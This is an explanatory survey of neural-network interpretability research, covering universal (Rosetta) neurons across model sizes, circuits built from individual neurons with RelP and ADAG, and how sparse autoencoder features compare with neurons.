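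Some neurons are easier to understand through their effects. One makes the model more likely to predict a year between 1700 and 2050, while others make a particular group of tokens less likely. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium has large outgoing weights but hardly raises any token's probability directly relative to the others. Increasing its activation enlarges the vector that enters the final LayerNorm. LayerNorm then scales the vector down, which weakens the signals for particular tokens and makes the prediction less certain. This neuron's function appears understandable, but someone looking for a concept in the text that activates it could easily miss it.

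### How the number of matches grows

GPT-2 Small had a much larger share of universal neurons than GPT-2 Medium, but Pythia-160M, which has as many neurons as GPT-2 Small, did not. It was therefore unclear whether larger models have a smaller share. In June 2026, Dravid and colleagues studied this in language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion.

They counted Rosetta neurons, a term from *Rosetta Neurons* (2023), which found common units in vision models with different designs and tasks. Two neurons in separately trained models form a Rosetta pair if each is the other's best match, the neuron in the opposite model whose activations correlate most closely with its own. Language models may divide text into tokens differently, so the team compared activations over stretches of text whose boundaries both models share.

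This rule sets no minimum correlation, so it could produce matches by accident. To check, the team shuffled the text positions in one model, which destroyed any real correspondence. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, and their number did not grow steadily with size.

With the real data, the number of Rosetta neurons grew in proportion to N^α, where N is the number of neurons and α was about 0.5 to 0.7. If α is 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons has about 10 times as many Rosetta neurons (50^0.6 ≈ 10), so their share of all neurons falls to about a fifth of what it was.

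The models in the main comparison also differed in their training data and methods. A smaller experiment avoided this by matching pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seeds, with the same amount of training at every size.

| Neurons in each model | Rosetta neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 517 | 16.8% |
| 6,144 | 778 | 12.7% |
| 12,288 | 1,535 | 12.5% |
| 36,864 | 3,156 | 8.6% |
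| 98,304 | 5,178 | 5.3% |

The largest model has 32 times as many neurons as the smallest and ten times as many Rosetta neurons, which gives an exponent of about 0.68. This trend is more informative than the percentages, which depend on how strict the test is. GPT-2 Medium also has 98,304 neurons, but only about a quarter as many passed the stricter test used by Gurnee and colleagues. When Dravid and colleagues loosened their matching rule, the counts rose but the exponent stayed well below 1.

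The counts did not rise steadily with size for DINOv3, a family of vision models, although they did for its predecessor, DINOv2. DINOv3's training includes an extra constraint on its intermediate representations, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this constraint changes how features are arranged among neurons.

### A limited budget for separating features

Dravid and colleagues explain the power law with a mathematical model in which features compete for clean neurons. They assume that a feature's importance is proportional to r^(−β), where r is its rank by importance and β is above 1. Each feature's isolation score s is measured in the neuron that represents it most cleanly. The score is the variance that the feature contributes to that neuron's activation, divided by the variance from everything else. A score of 3 means that the feature accounts for three quarters of the variance.

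The model assumes that training finds the scores that maximise

Σᵣ r^(−β) ln(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a clean feature cleaner is worth less than making a poorly separated one cleaner. The budget is limited because the total variance of the activations grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, and every neuron has some noise.

As in the capacity model of Scherlis and colleagues, the best solution equalises the value of a small improvement across all the features that receive part of the budget. This gives

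sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 for features ranked above r₀, and 0 for the rest

The sum of these scores grows as r₀^β. Since it must equal κN, r₀ grows as N^(1/β). In the model, a feature counts as a Rosetta neuron if its score reaches a fixed threshold above 1. Such a feature accounts for more than half of its neuron's variance, so no two can share a neuron. The number of Rosetta neurons also grows as N^(1/β), and an exponent of 0.6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7.

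Suppose β is 2 and the threshold is 3. Doubling r₀ from 10 to 20 requires a little over four times as many neurons in a network this small, and changes the scores as follows.

| Feature's rank | Score when r₀ = 10 | Score when r₀ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 399 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

The number of features that reach the threshold doubles from five to ten, but their neurons' share of the network falls by about half. The neurons also become clearer. The fifth feature accounts for 75% of its neuron's variance in the smaller network and 94% in the larger one. Features with a score of 0 can still be represented, but only by patterns across many neurons. The model therefore predicts that as networks grow, clear neurons become more numerous and clearer, while mixed neurons increase even faster. Dravid and colleagues call this the neuron polarization effect.

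The power law is weak evidence for this explanation. Nobody has measured β separately, and the model can fit any exponent between 0 and 1 with a suitable β. The model also assumes that there are more features than neurons, so its fit can't show that superposition is why the other neurons are mixed. Chance could also reduce the number of matches. If a feature has its own neuron in one training run but happens to share one in another, the two neurons may not match.

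The team also simulated the model and recovered the predicted exponents. But they built the predicted scores into the simulated neurons, so this shows only that matching can detect such a pattern, not that training produces one.

### Are Rosetta neurons clearer in larger models?

To test the prediction in language models, Dravid and colleagues compared each neuron's outgoing weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary. They calculated the kurtosis of these scores, which is high when a neuron strongly affects only a few tokens. The average kurtosis of Rosetta neurons rose with model size, while that of other neurons stayed near the value for a normal distribution. This held in the Pythia models and, broadly, in OPT and Qwen2.5.

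*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) bases this measure on earlier research, which found neurons that promote a small set of related tokens. Removing these neurons made a model worse at producing knowledge about the concept the tokens relate to. The paper proposes that high kurtosis indicates such neurons, and that a neuron with low kurtosis may combine several directions, each with high kurtosis.

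However, high kurtosis doesn't require the tokens to be related. The table gives the excess kurtosis for neurons that raise some tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary equally and leave the rest unchanged. A normal distribution has an excess kurtosis of 0.

| Tokens the neuron raises | Excess kurtosis | Is the effect easy to describe? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten related tokens | About 5,000 | Yes |
| Two unrelated groups of ten | About 2,500 | No |
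| Half the vocabulary, such as all tokens that begin with a space | −2 | Yes |

The mixed neuron scores far above zero, while the last neuron scores below zero despite its simple effect. Gurnee and colleagues found a real neuron much like the last one. It favours tokens that begin with a space over those that don't. The measure also doesn't capture effects that pass through later layers. A rising average therefore means that Rosetta neurons have more concentrated effects in larger models, which is only indirect evidence that each has one meaning.

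For vision models, the team showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether a single visual feature explained them. The share of neurons that passed rose with model size among Rosetta neurons and fell among the others. To check GPT-5.4's judgments, the team gave it ten new images for each neuron and asked which would activate the neuron. It was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But five of the ten images were the neuron's next strongest and the other five came from the bottom half of its range, so the check barely tests moderate activations.

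The team also measured the kurtosis of neurons' inputs just before the nonlinearity, a measure that works for both types of model. Kurtosis rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed flat or fell slightly for the rest. High kurtosis indicates that a neuron receives rare, strong inputs, whether or not those inputs have anything in common.

Dravid and colleagues treat all these measures as proxies. On their project page, they describe Rosetta neurons as "increasingly monosemantic" as models grow, but in the December 2026 version of the paper they say only that the results are consistent with this.

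Rosetta neurons seem important for the models' predictions. Setting 2,672 of them to zero in Pythia-160M worsened its predictions much more than removing equal numbers of other neurons from the same layers. But a neuron can be important without being clear, and it may be more important because it has several functions.

### A neuron that detects JavaScript

As Pythia and Qwen2.5 models grew, their Rosetta neurons increasingly fired most strongly on specialised text, especially code and mathematics. Random samples of other neurons showed no such shift. The models within each family were trained on the same mixture of data, so a change in the mixture can't explain the shift.

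Dravid and colleagues tested one of these neurons. They chose it from the Rosetta neurons in Pythia-6.9B whose strongest examples were JavaScript, because it fired most strongly on those examples. They used it to search a separate collection of functions in six programming languages, where JavaScript made up about 6% of the total. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had as much text as there was JavaScript in the collection.

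| Selection method | F1 for finding JavaScript |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 |
| A non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 |
| Word patterns learned from JavaScript examples | 0.83 |
| Asking Pythia-6.9B to name the language | 0.98 |
| The Rosetta neuron | 0.98 |

The neuron matched the full model's accuracy. It was about twice as fast because it sits in the middle of the network, so the later layers don't have to run. Further training on the selected code lowered GPT-2's perplexity on new JavaScript from 6.73 to 3.02, almost the same as with a perfect selection (3.01). Training on random code from the collection lowered it only to 3.59.

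The team had chosen the non-Rosetta neuron from the same layer in the same way, and its strongest examples had also looked like JavaScript. In the new collection, it fired on a wider range of code, including PHP. Describing it as a JavaScript neuron was therefore another case of the interpretability illusion, and its lack of a match in another model was a useful warning.

This is good evidence that the Rosetta neuron distinguishes JavaScript from five other languages. The collection contained only code, so the experiment doesn't show whether the neuron also activates on other kinds of text. Averaging over a whole function also hides how the neuron responds to individual tokens. The experiment compares only one neuron of each type, so we can't infer from the gap between 0.98 and 0.09 how much clearer Rosetta neurons usually are.

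### Matching is not the same as clarity

Two neurons can be highly correlated even if both are polysemantic. If a shared feature accounts for 90% of each neuron's variance and the rest is unrelated, their correlation is 0.9. Gurnee and colleagues found groups of near-duplicate neurons within one model, including 105 that fire at the beginning of a text. They suggested that neurons in a group might share a common feature but each also respond to different rare ones.

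Both models could even have neurons that mix the same unrelated meanings, for instance if the mixing comes from combinations missing from their shared data, as in the work of Dorrell and colleagues. These neurons would count as Rosetta neurons.

Clear neurons can also go unmatched. If one model has five neurons for the word "on" and another has three, at most three pairs can form. A feature with one neuron in the first model may be split among several in the second. If duplication or splitting becomes more common as models grow, the share of matches would fall even if the share of clear neurons didn't.

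The counts during training give another reason for caution. After only 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the largest Pythia model in the controlled experiment had 9,770 Rosetta neurons, almost twice as many as at the end. Counting matches can't show whether barely trained networks have many clear neurons for simple properties of text or just resemble each other because they have learned so little.

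A direct test would apply the same standard of clarity to randomly chosen neurons in models of different sizes. The ratings of ordinary neurons in the *Softmax Linear Units* study showed no sign of a steep decline with size, though they covered only strong activations. But in GPT-5.4's ratings of vision neurons, the share of non-Rosetta neurons that passed fell as the models grew. Most neurons are non-Rosetta, so the overall share of clear neurons probably fell too. Dravid and colleagues didn't run a comparable test on language models.

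## Explaining a model's behaviour with its own neurons

A researcher may be able to explain a single behaviour by finding the neurons that produce it and working out what they do in that context, without knowing everything else they respond to. This may be possible even if most neurons are mixed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this on ordinary language models, without the extra training that weight-sparse transformers require. They found circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of sparse autoencoder features.

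### How to test a circuit

Arora and colleagues mainly test agreement between a subject and its verb. Given "The secretary near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should score "has" higher than "have", even though the nearest noun is plural. Each example is paired with one in which the subject changes number, here "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four kinds of sentence, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and another 40 to test it. They measured m, the model's score for the correct verb form minus its score for the incorrect one.

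A circuit here is a set of neurons, and a neuron that matters at two token positions counts twice. To test a circuit, they replaced some neurons' activations with their averages and calculated two ratios:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

completeness = (m_rest − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

The average difference is m_full in the intact model, m_circuit when only the circuit's neurons keep their real activations, m_rest when only the other neurons do, and m_none when no neurons do. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness score is better.

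Suppose m_full is 5 and m_none is 1. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If the other neurons alone give 1.2, completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A circuit can be faithful but incomplete if the model has a second group of neurons that does the same job.

The attention layers keep running in both tests, so the circuits cover what the MLP layers contribute, but not how the model carries information about the subject to the position where it predicts the verb.

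### Measuring neurons before the projection

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than learned features. According to Arora and colleagues, this was partly because researchers had measured the MLP layer's output, after the layer projects its activations back down to the size of the residual stream. The coordinates of that output are not neurons in the sense used here, and the output has no privileged basis.

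Each neuron writes a fixed vector to the output, and that vector usually has nonzero values in nearly every coordinate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output has 4,096 coordinates, so describing one neuron's effect in terms of them may require thousands.

Measuring activations before the projection made the circuits about 100 times smaller, even though each layer has 14,336 neurons, more than three times the number of output coordinates. A few neurons had unusually large effects on the choice of verb, so a small set accounted for most of the total effect. The important neurons were spread fairly evenly through the model, while the important output coordinates were mostly in the last two layers.

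### Ranking neurons with RelP

The model has about 459,000 neurons, too many to ablate one at a time at every position. Researchers instead estimate each neuron's effect from a gradient, which measures how much m would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. They multiply the gradient by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences in a pair.

A gradient describes only very small changes, so it can mislead when the network is nonlinear. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues used ten points, each requiring a separate backward pass. The estimates can still be noisy in deep networks.

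They got better results from RelP, short for relevance patching, which needs one backward pass. The model first processes the sentence normally. When RelP then calculates gradients, it treats three kinds of quantity as constants, fixed at the values they had on that sentence:

- the factor by which each normalisation layer rescales its input
- the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others
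- the sigmoid in the activation function, SiLU(x) = x × sigmoid(x).

The last of these shows why this helps. If x is −2, the sigmoid is about 0.12 and SiLU outputs about −0.24. The ordinary gradient there is about −0.09, and multiplying it by the input gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. Treating the sigmoid as a constant 0.12 makes the gradient 0.12, and multiplying that by the input gives −0.24, exactly the output.

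Llama's neurons need one more correction because they are gated. Each computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and outputs SiLU(g) × u. Even with the sigmoid held constant, tracing the activation back through both g and u counts it twice. RelP therefore halves the gradient through each, so the contributions add up correctly from layer to layer.

RelP holds the attention weights constant, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word and not another. But its approximations affect only which neurons the researchers select, because they test the resulting circuits on the original model.

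Another team developed the method at about the same time. Their paper, *RelP* (2025), compared the method's estimates with the measured effects of swapping activations between prompts. The estimates were closer to those effects than estimates from ordinary gradients, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. The advantage is less clear for larger units, such as whole MLP layers and attention heads. On a benchmark that ranks these units, Arora and colleagues report an average error of 0.08 for both RelP and the best older method.

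### How neurons compare with learned features

Circuits of neurons found with integrated gradients still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features to work equally well. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which closed the gap with autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. RelP improved the circuits from those autoencoders only slightly.

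The main finding also held in two Gemma 2 models, where autoencoders with four times as many features did not give noticeably smaller circuits. It also held when the researchers searched for circuits without using the partner sentences, which matters because most behaviours of interest don't come with matched pairs of examples.

These circuits are also less likely to be artefacts of pruning than some circuits in weight-sparse models, because Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effect in the intact model. The completeness test checks that the model's behaviour depends on the circuits.

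But two circuits of the same size can differ in how easy they are to understand. The comparison counts units whether or not anyone can say what each one does, so the autoencoder circuits could still be easier to read. The autoencoders also fail to reconstruct part of the model's activations, and that part could enter a circuit as an extra unit with no clear meaning. Circuits made of neurons avoid this problem because they use the model's own activations.

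Subject-verb agreement may be an unusually favourable test for neurons. Almost every sentence depends on grammatical number, and the theories of superposition discussed earlier predict that common, important features are the most likely to get their own neurons. Rare features may be less likely to have them. Shabalin and Piotrowski, for instance, found almost no clear neurons for two-word phrases in dense models, although transcoder features often detect such phrases. A transcoder is a network that imitates an MLP layer using a few active units out of a large learned set.

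The connections between neurons are also far less sparse than the neurons themselves. Arora and colleagues ranked the connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons and needed about 100,000 of these connections to reach a faithfulness above 0.8. The quotation-mark circuit in a weight-sparse transformer had only nine connections.

### From Dallas to Austin

To see whether neurons could reveal steps of reasoning, Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model could have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin, or it could first identify the state as Texas. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used learned features to find evidence of the Texas step in a different model.

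The team added up the scores of the five most likely next tokens and kept each neuron that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total. This left 257 neurons, from which they hand-picked 23 whose automatic descriptions seemed especially meaningful. They sorted these into six groups and steered each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4.

| Group | Neurons | What some of them respond to | Did steering change the top answer? |
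|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in several languages; Washington, D.C. | Yes |
| State | 6 | "State" in several languages; statehood | No |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas | Yes |
| Texas | 2 | Texas | Yes, to capitals of other states |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts that mention capitals | Yes |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un" | Yes |

The Texas result is the most informative. With those two neurons suppressed, the model still named a state capital, but for the wrong state. This suggests that it represents the state in question separately from the instruction to name a capital. Experiments with learned features also support this. In Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, suppressing the features for "capital" makes the model answer "Texas".

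One neuron in the "say a capital" group, described as "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", had a large effect by itself. The team multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on 50 questions of the same type. For most questions, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

Huang and colleagues found no single neuron in GPT-2 XL that could change an answer, but they studied a different model and did not rank neurons by their effect on the output. The answer is also easier to change here because the state is already a likely alternative. In the Dallas question, "Texas" is usually the model's second choice, so weakening the support for capitals can be enough to make it the first.

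This is good evidence that some neurons have the roles their groups suggest. But the team chose both the neurons and the strength of steering for each group, which made it easier to find the expected effects. Steering also doesn't show that the 23 neurons are enough to produce the answer without the other 234.

### One role within a task

A small circuit can contain polysemantic neurons. One important neuron in the agreement circuits takes negative values on English plural subjects, such as "they", and positive values on what seem to be plural forms of the verb "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese.

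This resembles the chance collisions in toy models, which require units that can output negative numbers. Gated neurons can do this, unlike ReLU neurons. However, a single example doesn't show that chance caused the mixing.

All the agreement sentences are in English, so the neuron's Spanish and Portuguese meaning never comes up. That is why the neuron can have a clear role in this task even though it has several meanings in general.

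In a more striking example, the team gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that contributed to answers with a particular last digit. They scored each neuron by how often its contribution was higher for a random sum whose answer ended in that digit than for a random sum whose answer didn't. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score of 0 or 1 means the neuron's contribution separates the two groups perfectly.

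For every digit, at least one neuron scored above 0.9 or below 0.1. As a check, the team repeated the search with remainders after division by other numbers instead of digits. For numbers that share no factor with 10, such as 3 and 7, the scores stayed between 0.4 and 0.6.

The automatic descriptions mostly missed these roles. The best neuron for sums ending in 1 scored 0.999, but its description mentions the word "and" before lists. One for sums ending in 7 scored 0.990, and its description mentions years in discussions of US presidents. The description's two examples, 2017 and 1797, both end in 7, so this neuron may be less mixed than it seems and may respond when the next digit should be 7.

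Such an explanation applies only to the inputs the researchers studied. Someone who used the agreement neuron to detect plural subjects in multilingual text could get false positives from its other meaning. Silencing the neuron to change the model's grammar could also affect its Spanish.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar limit when they compared neurons with transcoder features. Neurons were about as clear as the features when judged only on their strongest activations, but noticeably less clear across their full range. For example, when translating the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons in one layer instead of a dedicated neuron for red. A transcoder feature that combined a few neurons had a clearer meaning, so the best unit for explaining a behaviour may be a small group of neurons.

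### What the explanations leave out

Arora and colleagues also manually excluded 12 neurons from their case studies. These neurons appeared in the circuits for every dataset at many token positions, and they seemed to be always active. Removing them makes it easier to see what is specific to a task. But a neuron that is always active may still be necessary for the right answer, so the remaining circuit isn't a full account of how the model produces that answer.

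The team acknowledges that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the Dallas case, selecting 23 of the 257 neurons made the circuit readable but left more than 90% of them unexplained. The team therefore calls for better ways to group neurons and describe what each group does.

### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated both jobs. For each neuron in a circuit, the system calculates how much each word in the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and how much the neuron raised or lowered the score of each likely answer. It does this because the nearby text often isn't enough to explain a neuron. The eight preceding tokens explained neurons' activations well only in the first three layers.

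The system then compares every pair of neurons. If a is the similarity of their inputs and b is the similarity of their effects, and both are positive, the overall similarity is

2ab / (a + b)

If either a or b is negative, the overall similarity is zero. Two neurons with a = 0.9 and b = 0.9 have a similarity of 0.9, but if b is only 0.1, their similarity is 0.18. This is meant to avoid grouping neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions. The system averages these similarities over many prompts and then divides the neurons into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups, such as 64 for the questions about capitals.

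Finally, language models describe the inputs and effects of each group, and the system scores the descriptions by correlation, as Bills and colleagues did for single neurons. For eight groups that people had assembled, the automatic descriptions scored about the same as an expert's for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and higher for effects (0.81 against 0.65). The comparison favours the system, though, because it used the same score to pick the best of 20 descriptions.

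On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the activations of the group labelled "capital city first token" to zero made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%. Doing the same to the "Dallas Texas" group reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. These effects fit the earlier account, and this time nobody had chosen the neurons or adjusted the strength of the intervention.

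But only one of the 25 groups tested on this question changed the top answer when silenced. The Texas step also didn't carry over well to another question, whose answer was Sacramento. Silencing the "Los Angeles California" group left Sacramento's probability at 89.1%, compared with 93% to 94% for most other groups. The model may have another way to identify California, or the system may have divided the relevant neurons among several groups.

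Arora and colleagues then studied a prompt that sometimes makes Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give dangerous advice about pills. They divided the neurons into 20 groups and generated 50 responses for each intervention. Without intervention, 28% of the responses were harmful.

| Automatic label | Harmful responses with the group silenced | With its activations doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
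| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first group has only 13 neurons, and its effects fit its label. The second responds to the word "ridiculous" in the prompt, and a reader might not have guessed that this word mattered. Both findings would be useful to anyone trying to make the model safer, although silencing the first group also raised the share of incoherent responses from 5% to 21%.

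Other labels were misleading. Silencing the group labelled "medication safety deflection" should have made harmful advice more common, but it eliminated that advice. Silencing "unsafe pill advice framing" should have made harmful advice rarer, but it doubled the rate. The system can therefore find groups of neurons that control a behaviour but label some of them wrongly, so researchers still need to test each label by intervening on the neurons.

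### Evidence from other researchers

Shabalin and Piotrowski built similar graphs from neurons in Gemma models and got more mixed results. Their replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output passes through the units in the graph instead of through unexplained remainders. With 10 to 100 units per token, features from one widely used set of transcoders scored higher than neurons, but features from another type of transcoder did not. Whether neurons do as well as learned features therefore depends partly on which learned features they are compared with.

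Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in a layer and trained a simple linear correction. This reproduced the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did. The transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately, but some of that extra accuracy seems to have had little effect on what the model predicted.

An informal forum post, *do we need sparsity afterall*, also reports that steering 100 neurons chosen with gradients reversed a model's prediction, while steering random neurons had almost no effect. This is weak evidence that gradients can identify a small set of influential neurons.

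A simpler method than ADAG may be enough to group units. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, asked GPT-5 mini to group units by their descriptions. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97. Suppressing these groups made the correct answer less likely. The units were transcoder features, so the result supports automated grouping more than it supports using neurons as the units. On arithmetic, the labels were too coarse to show the structure that earlier research had found, much as the descriptions of the addition neurons missed their last digits.

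Other research on addition suggests that the circuit researchers find can also depend on how they look for it. Shabalin and Piotrowski describe a 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, which traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18. When Shabalin and Piotrowski removed the contributions of the transcoder features that match these neurons, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 30.6%. The last-digit neurons that Arora and colleagues list are all in later layers. The neurons in layer 18 follow repeating patterns with several different periods, so they may represent the sum jointly, with no single neuron picking out a particular last digit. Later neurons could then convert that pattern into a digit. If so, a search for neurons with clear individual roles would find the end of the calculation but miss an essential earlier step.

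## Why researchers turned from neurons to learned features

When researchers were choosing a unit of explanation in 2022 and 2023, they did not yet know that circuits of neurons could be about as small as circuits of learned features. A simple counting argument seemed to rule neurons out. A layer with 512 neurons has 512 axes, and rotating them does not add any. If the layer represents thousands of features, they cannot each have their own axis. Giving each feature its own direction takes more directions than the layer has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap.

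### Choosing among three strategies

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues listed three ways to get one direction per feature: build models that don't use superposition, find the feature directions in an existing model, or combine the two.

Researchers wanted a complete list of a model's features, which might eventually let them claim, for example, that no feature related to deception takes part in a certain set of circuits. Elhage and colleagues also considered studying a model on one narrow range of inputs at a time, where the active features might happen to be orthogonal. They thought this was unlikely to support claims about the model's general behaviour. Circuits of neurons for a single task have the same limitation.

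The experiments and the cross-entropy argument described earlier led Bricken and colleagues to give up on building models without superposition, which had looked like the cleanest strategy. The cross-entropy argument holds only while a layer has too few states to separate the features, so the case against this strategy was weaker than their conclusion suggests.

Decomposing an existing model doesn't affect its performance, but it can take a lot of compute. For a layer with 10,000 neurons, learning 100 times as many features as neurons takes about 20 billion parameters, possibly more than the model itself has.

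### How a sparse autoencoder works

Dictionary learning is the general name for finding a set of directions such that each activation vector is a sum of only a few of them. Bricken and colleagues write a layer's activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is a direction of length 1, fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on that input, and b is a constant vector. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns all of these. Its encoder computes the strengths:

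f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

where Wₑ is a weight matrix and bₑ holds one bias per feature. The decoder then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second is an L1 penalty that keeps most features inactive. Researchers do not specify the features in advance.

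Two numbers can't normally determine three unknowns, but sparsity can make up for the missing information. Suppose a layer has two neurons and three features, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). If x is (3, 4), then C could be active with strength 5, or A and B with strengths 3 and 4, or a mixture of all three. The strengths add up to 5 for C alone, 7 for A and B, and something in between for the mixtures, so a penalty on total strength selects C alone. This is usually the right answer if features rarely occur together, but it is wrong when A and B were both active.

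In higher dimensions, the compressed-sensing result mentioned earlier implies that recovering k active features out of n takes on the order of k·log(n/k) dimensions. With 10 of 4,096 features active, that is about 60 dimensions, far fewer than 512, though this estimate ignores an unknown constant.

Finding the sparsest explanation of every activation vector would be too slow, but good approximate methods exist. Bricken and colleagues tried several but preferred the autoencoder, partly because it can learn from billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself can't extract. The autoencoder's encoder is a matrix followed by a ReLU, much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good at extracting features as the model is.

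### Why squared error was supposed to keep features clean

An autoencoder's units could also become polysemantic, in which case decomposing the model would achieve little. Bricken and colleagues used squared error to avoid this, because it doesn't favor mixed units as they found cross-entropy does. Suppose one unit is available for two equally common features, A and B, which never occur together and have orthogonal directions of length 1.

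| Direction of the unit | Error on A | Error on B | Average error | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Halfway between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The average error is the same, so the L1 penalty determines the outcome, and it favours the clean unit. The penalty also discourages spreading one feature over two orthogonal units, because activations of 0.71 on each add up to 1.41 instead of 1. But this reasoning assumes that A and B never occur together, and many features do occur together.

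The penalty also makes active features look weaker than they are. For a single feature of strength s, the loss (s − f)² + λf is lowest when the autoencoder's estimate f equals s − λ/2. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several later designs that control sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder, for instance, keeps a fixed number of the largest activations on each input.

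### Features against neurons in a small model

Bricken and colleagues tested the method on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

The Arabic feature described earlier came from this autoencoder. Arabic script makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. The share is 98% for strong activations and only 25% for the weakest, so even a carefully chosen feature was less specific when it fired weakly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. This is independent evidence that the feature represents Arabic script, because the autoencoder learned only from the layer's activations and had no information about how they affect the output.

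To compare typical features with neurons, one of the researchers rated 162 units without knowing which kind each was. He saw examples from 11 bands across each unit's range of activations, so his ratings avoid the weakness of those in *Softmax Linear Units*. In a separate test, the language model Claude wrote a description of each unit and then used that description to judge which tokens the unit made more likely.

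| Test | Neurons | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Median human rating (above 8 is "quite interpretable") | 0 | 12 |
| Claude's accuracy in identifying promoted tokens (guessing gives 50%) | 58% | 74% |
| Median correlation with the best match in a second model | 0.46 | 0.72 |

A median rating of 0 means that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis about a typical neuron. The gap between features and neurons is large, though two choices probably widened it. The team left out 460 features, about 11% of the total, that never or almost never fired. It also studied a model with only 512 neurons, which is very few for a language model. In the *Sparse Transformer* study, ordinary neurons became somewhat clearer as layers widened, so features might have a smaller advantage in a wider model.

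The team also shuffled the entries of the transformer's weight matrices before training an autoencoder. Many of the resulting features fired on a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the rest. This suggests that the clear features reflect something the model learned. However, Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a later study in which randomised models got similar interpretability scores to trained ones in several settings. Those scores may not capture a difference that people can see when they read the features.

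Clear features are of limited use if they leave out most of what the layer does. To check this, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and compared the damage with that of setting every activation to zero:

share recovered = 1 − (rise in loss with the reconstruction) / (rise in loss with zeros)

The share was 79% with 4,096 features and 94.5% with 131,072. The team cautions that the missing 21% may depend on a very large number of rare features, so the 79% doesn't mean that four fifths of the layer's features are known.

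Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model. In a comment on the paper by Bricken and colleagues, he reports that one neuron was enough to account for about 4% of the features, and two to ten neurons for another 4%. The other 92% were spread over more than ten neurons. The training loss doesn't favour or penalise features that line up with neurons, so this is evidence that most of the features really are spread out. But a learned feature would also look spread out if it wrongly combined several features that each line up with a single neuron.

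### Early results from deeper models

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), a separate team, published similar work at about the same time in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They mainly decomposed the residual streams of two Pythia models, and they scored features with the method that Bills and colleagues had used for neurons. In the early layers, learned features scored higher than the original coordinates, random directions and two older decomposition methods. This advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared by the last. The scores were also modest. The first five features in one layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

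The main comparison is with coordinates of the residual stream, so it provides little evidence about MLP neurons. A test of the features' effects, in which the model completed sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", was more encouraging. Changing the model's answer to a different name took fewer and smaller edits along learned features than along principal components, the directions in which activations vary most.

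### When features split

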